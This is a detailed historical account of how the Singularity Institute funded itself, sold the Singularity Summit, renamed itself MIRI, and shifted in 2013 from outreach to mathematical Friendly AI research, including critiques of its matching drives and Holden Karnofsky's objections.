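# How the Singularity Institute became MIRI: its fundraisers, the sale of the Singularity Summit and the 2013 turn to mathematical research

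## How the Singularity Institute raised money before 2013

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity that worked on the risks of AI smarter than humans. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000. The singularity in its name is the hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence and start to design their own successors. On its tax forms, the institute first described its purpose as creating a "Friendly" self-improving AI, meaning one that keeps humane goals as it changes itself. By 2010, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it instead described its purpose as developing the theory of such a system and supporting other people's research. In January 2013, just after selling its annual conference, the charity renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute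 (MIRI), and that spring it turned from public outreach towards mathematics.

Before 2013, research was one of the institute's several activities, and not clearly the main one. From 2006 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, a public conference on AI and future technology. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog on reasoning and AI, which the institute maintained and where many of its donors first came across its ideas. Visiting fellows stayed for two or three months. In 2011 the institute held camps that taught techniques for clear thinking, and in 2012 it spun that programme off as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011, became executive director that November.

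### How a matching challenge works

The institute's public appeals were mostly matching challenges. In a matching challenge, one or more backers promise a sum, say $100,000, and the charity announces the promise and a deadline. The backers then match each dollar that others give before the deadline, up to the promised sum. If others give $60,000, the backers owe $60,000 and the charity receives $120,000. If others give $100,000, the charity receives $200,000 and any further donations are unmatched.

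During the 2010 drive, Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, told donors that matching gifts from companies such as Google and Microsoft also qualified for the backers' match. A dollar from an employee of such a company could therefore become four, because the employer would add one dollar and the backers would match both.

| Drive | Dates | Cap | Backers | Result | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
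| 2006 Singularity Challenge | 20 Dec 2005 – 19 Feb 2006 | $100,000 | Peter Thiel | Filled | – |
| 2007 Matching Challenge | Announced 2007 | $400,000 | Thiel and others | Unclear | Research, education and outreach |
| 2010 Singularity Research Challenge | To 28 Feb 2010 | $100,000 | Several donors | Filled | All activities, or a project of the donor's choice |
| Tallinn–Evans Challenge | 21 Dec 2010 – 20 Jan 2011 | $125,000 | Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans | Apparently a success; no figure | Research, the Summit, public education |
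| Summer 2011 | To 31 Aug 2011 | $125,000 | Nineteen named backers | No figure in the announcement | Research and the Summit |
| Winter 2011 | End of 2011 | $100,000 | None named | 20% full at the time of the appeal | The Summit, a website, research documents |
| Summer 2012 | July 2012 | $150,000 | "Matching backers" | Filled on 29 July | Launching CFAR, a larger research team |

Three of these results are well supported. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, paid his first match in full, and Timelines treats that match as the start of his decade as an important funder. The counter for the 2010 drive stopped at exactly $100,000. The summer 2012 drive reached its cap two days early, according to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012).

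The result of the 2007 challenge is less clear. *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, quoted a backer who had pledged $200,000, plus $50,000 more if donors matched half the challenge within 45 days. The institute's tax filings list large gifts for that year of $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. None reaches $200,000, so either the challenge fell short or some of the money arrived in another year.

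The evidence that the Tallinn–Evans drive succeeded is a remark on LessWrong the following summer, in which a donor took its success for granted. The winter 2011 appeal is an odd case because Louie (2011), in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, asked for donations without mentioning a match.

### What the money was for

The 2007 pitch was about research. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* passed on an announcement that the money would fund a long-term programme to develop safe systems of that kind. Later appeals spread the money more widely. Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Evans, who ran a mobile-app startup, backed a drive for what MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* described as research, the Summit and public education. (MIRI later put its new name into these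 old announcements, which is why they seem to mention an organisation that did not yet exist.)

By 2011 the institute was publishing lists of plans with its fundraising drives. In the summer, MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) promised seven things for the coming year: a Summit, several papers including three book chapters, a clearer website, a document of open problems in Friendly AI, more research associates, more varied funding, and a written case for existential risk reduction as philanthropy. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or something comparably permanent. The winter appeal repeated six of the seven items, leaving out only the papers because the institute now counted the chapters as written. The drives were only a few months apart, and staff had begun work on the website and the open problems, but people who gave to both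 were offered largely the same plans each time.

A LessWrong reader also noted that the first item on the winter list, the Summit, roughly broke even or made a little money, so an extra donation would not affect whether it took place.

The early 2010 drive came closest to offering donors something specific to fund. They could give to the general fund or earmark a gift for a named proposal, often an academic paper. One donor cut back on personal spending to put $500 towards a paper on "hard takeoff", a very fast rise of AI to superhuman ability. Another earmarked €35 for a paper on collective action but expected the money to end up in the general fund. When the drive's counter reached $100,000, the general fund accounted for $78,455, leaving about $21,500 in earmarked gifts.

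Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, later wrote that most people had no interest in funding specific projects and that the drive had specifically funded only two papers. He said the institute had badly underestimated how hard it would be to find skilled people to write the rest, and that its promised system for reporting progress to donors had failed. Some papers did appear in some form. One on the coherence of human goals went to a 2010 conference on general AI, and the collective-action paper was submitted to a book. An outside author took on a paper about AI risk and philanthropy but never delivered it. This was a poor result for a drive that had offered named projects, though Shulman deserves credit for being frank about it. Since donors had mostly left the choice of project to the institute, few could say they had paid for a particular paper and not received it.

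### Did a match double a gift?

In the summer 2011 announcement, the institute invited readers to "double your impact". A matched donation has double the impact only if the backers would otherwise have kept their money or spent it on something the donor cared less about. If the backers would have given a share *q* of their pledge anyway, a matched dollar brings the charity 1 + (1 − *q*) dollars, which is two if *q* is zero and one if *q* is one.

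As soon as the drive opened, a LessWrong reader asked whether the backers had signed an agreement to spend the money on a giant party if nobody else gave. If they hadn't, the reader asked, why wouldn't they simply donate it when the drive closed?

One backer, Guy Srinivasan, took up the party idea. He announced a plan, which he called non-binding, to give his $1,100 pledge in proportion to the drive's success. If the drive reached 80% of its goal, the institute would get 80% of his pledge and he would spend the rest on a party he would not otherwise have held. His match therefore depended on public donations, but his share was under 1% of the $125,000. If the other backers would all have given regardless, $125,000 from the public brought the institute an extra $126,100, or about $1.01 for each dollar.

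Even when every matching pledge is sincere, a single gift may not bring in any extra matching money. If a drive would reach its goal without that gift, other donations will release the full match anyway. Nobody can know in advance that a drive will reach its goal, but the more likely this seems, the weaker the claim that a single gift is doubled.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, considered running its own donation matches in December 2011 but decided that it would feel dishonest. GiveWell's *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving* called a match "illusory" when the large donor would have given anyway, and guessed that this was usually so. A match could be real if a funder wanted a project to go ahead and offered part of the cost on condition that others cover the rest, or if a funder made a gift truly conditional in order to draw other people's giving towards a favoured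 charity. GiveWell distrusted the second arrangement too, because donors who respond to it reward funders for making unconditional gifts conditional.

Srinivasan described his party plan in the comments there and admitted that making a match real felt somewhat like extortion. Holden Karnofsky, a co-director of GiveWell, agreed. He argued that if enough donors refused to respond to such threats, backers would lose the incentive to make them and would just give the money.

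The institute would probably have received most of the matching money even without the matches. Evans had long been a donor before he backed one. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists lifetime totals of $639,196 for Evans and $1,631,447 for Tallinn, including matching funds. People who give on that scale over many years would probably have given in January 2011 too.

Thiel made a more flexible offer in December 2010. At an event for wealthy guests in Silicon Valley, he promised to match gifts to eight organisations, including the institute, up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation, as Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* reported. Guests who chose one group over the others therefore directed some of Thiel's money. This was closer to the standard in the essay *The counterfactual validity of donation matching*, which advises donors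 to take a match seriously only when the funder will match gifts to any charity.

The drives still had some use, because a deadline gets people to act. When the institute reminded LessWrong readers in the last days of the 2010 drive that it was $11,840 short, a running tally soon showed $4,500 from 45 donors. *Participating in Donation Matching*, by jefftk, defends matching as a way for people who care about something to ask others to join them. Even GiveWell later partly accepted matching. In late 2019 it ran a campaign in which 740 new donors used up $250,000 of matching money, and in 2020 it announced regular matches, with checks that the backers would not have given otherwise. MIRI still raises money this way, and its December 2025 drive took in $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching (MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026).

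### Small gifts and the tax test

The institute had another, stronger reason to want small donors. An American public charity has to show that enough of its support comes from the public, usually at least one-third over five years, according to the IRS guidance *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. A charity between 10% and one-third can still qualify, but it has to show that it should under what the IRS calls the facts and circumstances. Large gifts from one donor do little to meet the requirement because, as The Tax Adviser's *Public support for not for profits* explains, whatever a donor gives above 2% of the five-year total does not count as public support.

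The institute described the rule to its donors and told them it was running short. Its description had one outdated detail, a four-year test period. The IRS had extended the period to five years in temporary rules in 2008, and the final rules are in Federal Register (2011).

Suppose a charity takes in $2.5 million over five years. One donor gives $1,250,000, two others give $400,000 each, and the remaining $450,000 comes in small gifts. Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the total, or $50,000, so the three large donors add $150,000. The small gifts count in full. Public support is $600,000, or 24% of the total, which is above the minimum but below the safe level.

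If the charity now raises another $300,000 and its largest donor gives all of it, the total becomes $2.8 million and the limit per donor rises to $56,000. Public support is then $618,000, or 22%, which weakens the charity's claim to public charity status even though it has more money. If the same donor instead gives $150,000 as a match and small donors give the other $150,000, public support is $768,000, or 27%.

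At the one-third threshold, each dollar from small donors makes room for roughly two more from large donors who are already over the limit. This works even if the match is illusory in GiveWell's sense. The backer may have been going to give the money anyway, but the small gifts made it safer to accept.

### The 2011 interview and the 2009 theft

In February 2011, Karnofsky (2011) interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows programme, and others connected with the institute. They put expenses at about $500,000 a year and income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000. The institute relied heavily on Thiel, who had given $250,000 of that income, between 36% and half. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000, the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, $50,000, and Salamon $36,000. The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. Together, these salaries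 and the fellows programme took up around four-fifths of the budget.

Karnofsky asked what the institute would do with substantially more money and was told it had no immediate plans for it. Building a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but the staff were still laying the groundwork.

That answer did not help the institute with donors. When a reader brought it up in the comments on the winter 2011 appeal, Muehlhauser replied that Murray had not represented the institute's positions well and that the interview was old. The institute had since published a strategic plan. Louie went much further, saying that Karnofsky himself had picked Murray, that Murray knew nothing about the finances, and that it was a lie to call the result an interview with the institute.

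Karnofsky replied that he had written to Vassar, who put him in touch with Murray. He had then sent Murray the notes, and Willey and Vassar had both supplied corrections before he published them. Louie conceded that he had known none of this. His complaint about procedure was therefore unfounded, though Muehlhauser's point that the plans had changed still holds. Even so, it is telling that two senior officers read "no immediate plans" for more money and did not correct it.

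In November 2009 Willey, then an intern, uncovered an embezzlement. The institute reported a loss of $118,803 from the theft that year, though an early police report had put it at $51,000. In December it made Willey chief compliance officer. In 2011, readers of *SIAI fundraising*, a LessWrong discussion of the institute's tax filings, could still find little explanation of the loss. One recalled that Vassar had emailed supporters in December 2009 to say that the institute had trusted someone who took advantage of it, and that the legal case limited what else he could say.

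Muehlhauser said in 2012 that two former employees had taken the money and that the institute had won judgments requiring both to repay it, but had recovered only several thousand dollars. It had also reduced the number of its bank accounts, which at least three staff members and an outside treasurer now checked. The missing sum was larger than the total outside donors gave in the 2010 research challenge, which closed about three months after the loss was discovered.

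### Karnofsky's case against giving

In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010) that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. He set out his reasons at length in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), arguing that the institute's plan was wrong on its merits and that the organisation was badly suited to carry it out.

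Karnofsky began with the plan's best case, in which the institute builds an extremely powerful AI, has a formal argument that its goals are Friendly, and has had a hundred of the world's best people check the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if someone then switched the AI on. The argument might contain an error, its definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI's picture of the world might have a flaw that shows only later. Complicated plans usually fail without feedback, and this one allowed for no experiment beforehand.

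Karnofsky's second objection, which drew the most discussion, distinguished tools from agents. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to drive it. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the result. He argued that nearly all existing software can run as a tool, so a very capable AI probably could too, and people could then use it to study the safety of agents. As far as he could see, the institute simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent. He thought that its work, if it had any effect, would raise the risk.

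He also doubted that the work would ever matter. In his view, it would matter only if general AI arrived in a sudden jump, and if the world had not changed so much by then that earlier theory was useless. Writing that theory now seemed to him a bit like designing Facebook before the internet existed, a comparison from his exchange with Tallinn that GiveWell (2011) had published.

Karnofsky was just as blunt about the organisation, which he said published little for its size while its staff spent their time on blog posts and rationality training. Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were publicly associated with it, but Karnofsky had found no statement from either that endorsed its specific views, and he suspected they might simply like the Summit. The theft came to 22% of a $541,080 budget, and he considered it a major failure of hiring or controls.

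Some supporters told him that the stakes justified donating even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected that reasoning and pointed out that the institute's leading figures did too. He recommended that donors who cared about the cause put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which they could recommend grants later. He argued that withholding the money would give the institute a reason to improve.

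Muehlhauser had read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and agreed with a surprising amount of it. He wrote that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser added in the comments under the post that the institute was already making comprehensive changes.

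Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky did not change their position on tools and agents. Yudkowsky argued that a planning tool and an agent would be much alike internally, and that either would need people who could see what a piece of mathematics implies for things humans value. He also argued that tools had hidden dangers of their own. Muehlhauser added that agents are tempting to build because they are powerful, so even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh might build an agent. He also said the case for worrying about AI did not depend on a sudden jump.

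His answer to the charge that the institute did everything except research was more practical. He said a serious Friendly AI team would need a few million dollars a year and a supply of exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. Until recently the institute had had neither, so it had worked on building a movement, through LessWrong and the Summit among other things. He saw little sense in cutting off its funding now, because repairing an organisation that already had donors and experience would be easier than starting another. This is a fair defence of the institute's past, but it would no longer excuse a lack of research once the institute had the money and the people.

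Karnofsky was not persuaded. He attributed much of the remaining disagreement to deep differences in outlook, and he still thought the institute should stand up to comparison with every charity seeking donations, including those outside its small field.

Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) took the risks of advanced AI far more seriously. He had once guessed that experts had good reasons for their lack of concern, and the difference between tools and agents had seemed a strong candidate for such a reason. He changed his mind after getting to know AI researchers better and seeing the reception of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject. In the longer document behind the post, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he also reconsidered how much weight to give metrics and feedback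 loops. In 2012 he had criticized the institute for lacking them.

Even if all of that is true, the institute could still have been poorly run in 2012. But Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and was then led by Karnofsky, later funded MIRI. Open Philanthropy said its write-up of one grant reflected his opinions, among others'. It is now first on MIRI's list of recent contributors, with $15.9 million.

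## Selling the Singularity Summit and changing the name

Until the end of 2012, the Singularity Summit was the institute's main way of reaching the public. The institute founded it in 2006 with Kurzweil and Thiel and held the first one at Stanford University. From 2009 the Summit alternated between New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the event usually had about 25 speakers over two days and an audience of more than 800.

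The Summit's programme ranged well beyond AI risk. In 2010 the speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of the AI company DeepMind, while another talk covered how a strain of mouse regrows tissue. In 2012 the psychologist Steven Pinker spoke about the history of violence, and others covered personal genomics and viruses. Only a small share of the talks, such as Muehlhauser's in 2012, presented the institute's own case.

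Admission to the Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began charging and taking sponsors, according to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor's reading of the institute's tax filings. A weekend ticket cost $498 in 2009, Forbes (2009) reported, and MIRI advertised two-day tickets at $635 in August 2012. The Summit made its first surplus in 2010. The prospective donor had not expected it to make money, and thought that losing the Summit would hurt the cause.

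How much the Summit earned depends on what is counted. Anissimov (2011), the institute's media director, wrote in *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute* that the 2011 Summit had raised over $300,000. A third came from Tallinn, a third from other donors during or just after the event, and a third from tickets. Eight hundred people paying the 2009 price would have spent almost $400,000, so either his ticket figure was net of costs or many people got in cheaply. The Summit also probably did not prompt all of the gifts, since Tallinn was already a large donor. Muehlhauser later wrote, in the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), that the Summit had reduced some donations, because some supporters bought tickets instead of donating or gave less because they had bought one.

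### The offer

Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education company that Kurzweil co-founded, had been teaching students and executives about fast-moving technologies since 2009. In late 2011 it approached the institute about buying the Summit, as Muehlhauser told supporters in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013).

The institute had been planning to keep the Summit. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), from that August, listed it as one of four top priorities. The institute wanted corporate sponsors for it and hoped to run profitable Summits abroad. The plan also proposed handing rationality training to a separate organisation so that the institute could focus on Friendly AI research. In the LessWrong thread where the Singularity Institute (2011) presented the plan, a reader asked why the same logic didn't apply to the Summit. The reply was that the institute might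 spin it off at some point, but rationality training came first. In December, Anissimov was still telling supporters that Willey and Muehlhauser were working hard to expand the Summit brand.

In mid-2012 the institute decided to negotiate and, provisionally, to cut back its outreach if the deal went through. That July, in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, Muehlhauser wrote that supporters were anxious to see a shift from movement-building to Friendly AI research, and that he had been fighting for one since he became director. He presented the CFAR spin-off as a substantial part of that shift, but he didn't describe the Summit that way and urged readers to register for the next one, in October.

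Muehlhauser later wrote, in the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, that the institute would have kept running the Summit if Singularity University had not bought it. The institute therefore gave up the Summit because of the offer, although it already wanted to concentrate on research. The August 2011 plan is the best evidence of that earlier wish, because it predates Singularity University's approach. Muehlhauser's remarks in July 2012 are weaker evidence, since by then he may already have been preparing supporters for a smaller institute.

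### The terms and the price

Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December 2012 that it had acquired the Singularity Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the singularity.org domain, which the institute had been using only since July. The institute had to find a new name and would remain a co-producer of the Summit in some later years. Singularity University planned a larger event built around the subjects it taught, including robotics, energy, medicine and design.

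In the same announcement, Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that the money would help the institute expand its technical research. The institute was looking to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) told supporters that most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team".

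Neither side announced a price, and Muehlhauser told supporters only that the deal brought "a sizable chunk of funding". The most likely places to find it are the full tax filings and accountants' reviews for 2012 and 2013, which MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists. The yearly totals in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the tax data, do not separate the sale from other income, but they give a rough upper limit on the price.

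Singularity University probably paid well under $1 million for the Summit, judging by the institute's revenue and donations. Revenue rose from $946,356 in 2011 to $1,633,946 in 2012. MIRI counted about $1.57 million in donations from March 2013 to February 2014, excluding gifts in kind, and said its funding had grown by about 75% over the year before. That implies roughly $900,000 in donations for the earlier year, which leaves about $700,000 of the 2012 revenue for everything else, including Summit tickets, sponsorship and whatever Singularity University paid before the end of December. Donations account for most of the $1,722,383 in revenue for 2013, leaving little room for a large second payment that year. This estimate is approximate because the donation figures run from March and the tax figures from January.

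### "Mission Accomplished Well Enough"

The institute also opened its winter matching challenge on the day of the announcement. Eight backers, including Evans and Srinivasan, promised to match up to $115,000 in donations. The institute later moved the deadline from 5 January to 20 January.

The Singularity Institute (2012) wrote on LessWrong that the time had come to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." (On its own site, MIRI (2012) first said just "Mission Accomplished" and then qualified it.) The institute argued that twelve years of movement-building had produced a community large enough to supply qualified researchers, whom it could hire if it could afford them. It said it would spend a much larger share of its donations on research in 2013.

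The appeal gave little evidence that money was the main obstacle. The institute had hired two researchers in 2012, Kaj Sotala and Alex Altair, and had held a week-long workshop on a Friendly AI problem that November. But one of its plans for the coming months was to "try hard to recruit" enough mathematical talent to launch a Friendly AI team, which suggests that funding salaries would not be enough to attract mathematicians. In the comments, Yudkowsky said he suspected that with enough money he could find core researchers by seeking them out and talking to them directly, but that he hadn't tried it. The appeal didn't give a budget or a number of hires, and several of the other plans were for the new name, a website and ebooks of existing writing.

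The institute still needed donations after selling the Summit because it had set aside most of the proceeds for Friendly AI researchers and needed other money for its daily operations. A year earlier, Anissimov had put the payroll at about $350,000 a year, with roughly $500,000 in the bank. The sale had also ended the income from the Summit. The announced terms did not require a separate fund, so the institute could apparently have used the proceeds to pay its bills. Keeping the money apart gave donors who wanted research some assurance that it would not be spent on office costs. But the institute advertised the winter drive as a way to "help fund our research program", although the donations would also have to pay for much else.

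By the January newsletter, the drive had raised $93,000, or 81% of the target. One LessWrong reader gave $20,000 on top of $110,000 earlier in the year, and another gave $20.

### Letting go of CFAR

One prospective donor asked in the comments whether a donation would do more good at CFAR, which was starting its own fundraiser. Yudkowsky thought it would probably do slightly more good there, because CFAR was young and short of funds and the institute needed CFAR to succeed. But the institute was already giving CFAR money and would probably lend it more, so he was close to recommending a coin flip. Muehlhauser advised giving to whichever organisation the donor was more excited about. The donor gave $250 to the institute.

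During the drive for Friendly AI research, Yudkowsky said that he knew of no good way to find more funding or core researchers without the rationality community, and that he had spent years trying other things before LessWrong began to work. He said his backup plans looked a lot like founding CFAR again. The institute was therefore giving up movement-building on the understanding that CFAR would continue part of it.

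Muehlhauser added that people who found the institute through an interest in rationality tended to be more useful than those who came through an interest in the singularity. That made the Summit easier to part with. He listed exceptions, including major donors such as Thiel and Evans.

CFAR took a while to become financially independent. It had tax-exempt status by July 2012, ran five workshops that year, and took on Salamon as its executive director. In the January newsletter, Muehlhauser wrote that it ran entirely on its own funding, only weeks after Yudkowsky had talked about gifts and a likely loan. CFAR reported contributions of $70,493 for 2012 and $346,064 for 2013 on its tax form, so its donor base mostly arrived in the second year. Some people who had supported the institute for its rationality work moved their donations to CFAR, as the institute had intended.

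### Choosing "MIRI"

The institute announced its new name on 30 January 2013. The sale of the Summit had required it to drop the old one, to avoid confusion with Singularity University, but it could choose the replacement itself. One LessWrong commenter said that almost everyone who didn't know both organisations well mixed them up, including nearly every journalist. Another said that people in the pub who had heard of the singularity responded with "ah, Kurzweil!"

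In its announcement, MIRI said it had done market research but did not say how many people it had asked. Researchers had told it that they might feel awkward working for an organisation with a narrow or "partisan" name. They also warned that an organisation's activities can change, so the name should be general. MIRI cited academic models such as the Stanford AI Laboratory, the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study. The name "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" was general, and a mathematician could put it on a CV without having to explain the singularity.

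The website moved to intelligence.org around the end of February, after the institute failed to get miri.org. In a welcome post, MIRI said the design reflected its shift from "movement-building" to technical research, with its research and research advisers prominent on the home page. The new site averaged 28,613 unique visitors a month in 2013, about twice as many as the old domain. Muehlhauser judged the move clearly worthwhile, though the visitor counts don't separate researchers from other visitors.

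LessWrong readers mostly approved of the name change. Several had found the old name clunky, and one thought "singularity" sounded pseudoscientific. One disliked the change but attributed this to nostalgia. Another suggested that "Volcano Lair Doom Institute" would have been cooler. One reader noticed that the top search result for "Miri" was a *Star Trek* episode about a planet where a disease has killed all the adults, and the surviving children have to learn that it will kill them too. A staff member replied that they had seen the search result but hadn't read the plot.

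### After the sale

Willey, who had organised the last three Summits, left the institute at the end of 2012. She had married and moved to Michigan, and Muehlhauser said she left because of the move and the sale. Vassar had resigned more than a year earlier but stayed on the board. Muehlhauser gave him much of the credit for making the Summit worth buying, and called the sale the non-profit equivalent of "a successful exit", the term investors use for selling a start-up at a profit.

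The Summit did not take place in 2013. The institute was still supposed to co-produce it for the next couple of years, but this took little effort, and the buyer, Singularity University, controlled the schedule. When Muehlhauser reviewed the year, Singularity University had not set a date for the next Summit. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) lists no Summit in the institute's outreach for that year, and the institute's archive of talks ends with 2012. Singularity University had announced a larger conference but did not hold one in either year.

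The institute held a much smaller event of its own in April 2013 to relaunch itself as MIRI. About 65 people attended, most of them close friends of the institute. It had invited several major journalists, but the event led to no major press stories.

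## The 2013 case for mathematics over outreach

On 13 April 2013, MIRI (2013) published *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, in which Muehlhauser explained the charity's decisions to put less effort into public outreach and to move its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. Staff had spent dozens of hours on these decisions since January and consulted more than twenty outside advisers.

### Less outreach

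Muehlhauser doubted that more outreach would add much to what the Summits had already achieved, and he thought Oxford and Cambridge could now do it better. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was doing more to bring AI risk to the public, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was starting to do the same. MIRI could not match their prestige. He pointed to the press coverage that CSER had attracted in November 2012.

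He offered no evidence that outreach had reached its limit. The argument from prestige is more convincing, but the CSER coverage can't have been the original motive, because MIRI had provisionally decided in mid-2012 to cut outreach. The argument also applies only where a famous university's name helps, such as in persuading a newspaper to take AI risk seriously. Many of MIRI's donors had come through LessWrong, which didn't rely on academic prestige.

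### Why mathematics won

MIRI had been doing three kinds of research. Expository research explains ideas that specialists have shared only in conversation or on old mailing lists. Strategic research studies how technology will develop and what people can do now to improve the outcome. Friendly AI research addresses the technical problem itself.

MIRI gave exposition lower priority because Muehlhauser thought there was nearly enough of it and doubted that more introductions were worth paying for. Thousands of people read MIRI's short explanations on its website, and staff sent them to dozens of new contacts a month. Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy were about to publish a survey of proposals for handling AI risk, and Bostrom was finishing *Superintelligence*.

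Strategic research was a harder case, since he thought good strategic work was very valuable. Shulman would spend nearly all of 2013 on it. But MIRI could not easily buy more, because few people had the knowledge and judgement to do it, and newcomers struggled to catch up because insiders had never clearly written down most of their analysis. Academics were also slow to take an interest, because the work crosses disciplines, involves speculation and depends on assumptions they may not share. One such assumption is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.

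Within Friendly AI research, Muehlhauser distinguished "philosophy problems" from "math problems". A philosophy problem is one that nobody yet knows how to state precisely. His example was how to extrapolate human values, or roughly, how to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. A math problem is precise enough for a mathematician to start work on. One example is the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty a proof-based system has in trusting a modified version of itself. MIRI hoped to eventually turn every philosophy problem into a math problem.

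Muehlhauser cited precedents for this, including Claude Shannon's 1948 theory, which turned "information" from a loose idea into a quantity, so that learning that an event of probability *p* has happened gives you log₂(1/*p*) bits. He also cited Andrey Kolmogorov on complexity, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern on rational choice. But these are all successes, so they can't show how often such attempts fail. A precise definition can also leave out part of the original question. Shannon's measure doesn't depend on what a message means, which is no problem for a telephone engineer, but a definition of human values with a similar gap could be disastrous.

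MIRI passed over philosophy problems in 2013 because it was hard to pay for good work on them and hard to interest academics in them. For mathematics, MIRI already had Yudkowsky, who in Muehlhauser's view had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory. A mathematician with the right background could also quickly grasp a well-stated problem and enjoy it without believing that AI was dangerous. As evidence, Muehlhauser reported that MIRI had recently posted a draft result on its blog and that several professional mathematicians had commented on it within hours, including Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

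This was impressive for a charity that had held its first research workshop only five months earlier. But writing a comment may take a few minutes, and MIRI needed people who would spend months on its problems. Mathematicians who join because a problem is interesting may also leave for a more interesting one.

### Workshops before hires

Nine days before the strategy post, Muehlhauser had explained the thinking behind MIRI's spending in *The Lean Nonprofit* (2013). He took it from Eric Ries's business book *The Lean Startup*. Ries advises new companies to release a crude version of their product quickly, run experiments to learn what customers want, and change strategy when the results show they should. The founder of Zappos, for example, tested whether people would buy shoes online before he had any stock. He photographed shoes in local shops, put the pictures on a website, and bought each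 pair at full price when somebody ordered it.

A charity can't rely on sales in this way, and popularity may lead it away from its purpose. Muehlhauser's example was World Vision sending surplus Super Bowl T-shirts to Zambia, which brought good press and a better overhead ratio but probably wasn't an efficient way to help anyone. He proposed that a charity keep its mission fixed and use quick experiments to choose how to pursue it.

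MIRI's experiments were its research workshops. Four people had attended the first, in November 2012, and twelve were attending the second when the strategy post appeared. Muehlhauser expected later workshops to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each, so Salamon's 2011 salary of $36,000 would have paid for seven. MIRI could vary the participants and format to see which combinations produced results, without committing to anyone for more than a few weeks.

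The December 2012 appeal had given donors the impression that MIRI could hire qualified researchers if it had the money. An earlier plan on LessWrong, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, had proposed an endowment to fund core researchers. Now Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI might or might not hire mathematicians. Money was somewhat of a constraint, but he mainly wanted to learn how to produce this research efficiently before hiring anyone. That was sensible, and MIRI had set aside most of the Summit money for a future team. Still, anyone who had given that winter to pay for new researchers could fairly conclude that the need was less urgent than the appeal had suggested.

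MIRI could learn quickly from workshops whether a group of people could prove theorems together, but not whether the theorems would make AI any safer, so Karnofsky's 2012 complaint about the lack of feedback still applied. Around the end of 2013, Muehlhauser acknowledged that MIRI hadn't yet put much of the lean approach into practice.

### The case to donors

In June, Muehlhauser wrote MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) for people comparing causes. Effective altruism is the attempt to do as much good as possible with the time and money available, and many of its supporters gave to global health. He started from a dissertation by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued that the path civilisation takes over the very long run matters most in expectation. Humanity could survive for billions of years, so a small improvement in its prospects could outweigh any benefit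 that ends with the present generation.

In a footnote, Muehlhauser gave the argument in five steps, which Beckstead had suggested without necessarily endorsing them:

1. Roughly speaking, only humanity's future matters.
2. That future depends far more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else.
3. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop better.
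4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do this.
5. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

Muehlhauser compared the situation to launching a probe towards distant solar systems that the expansion of the universe will soon put permanently out of reach. After that, nothing on Earth can affect those systems except by changing what is in the probe. He thought people today would similarly influence the far future almost entirely through their effect on superintelligence, which he considered probably inevitable.

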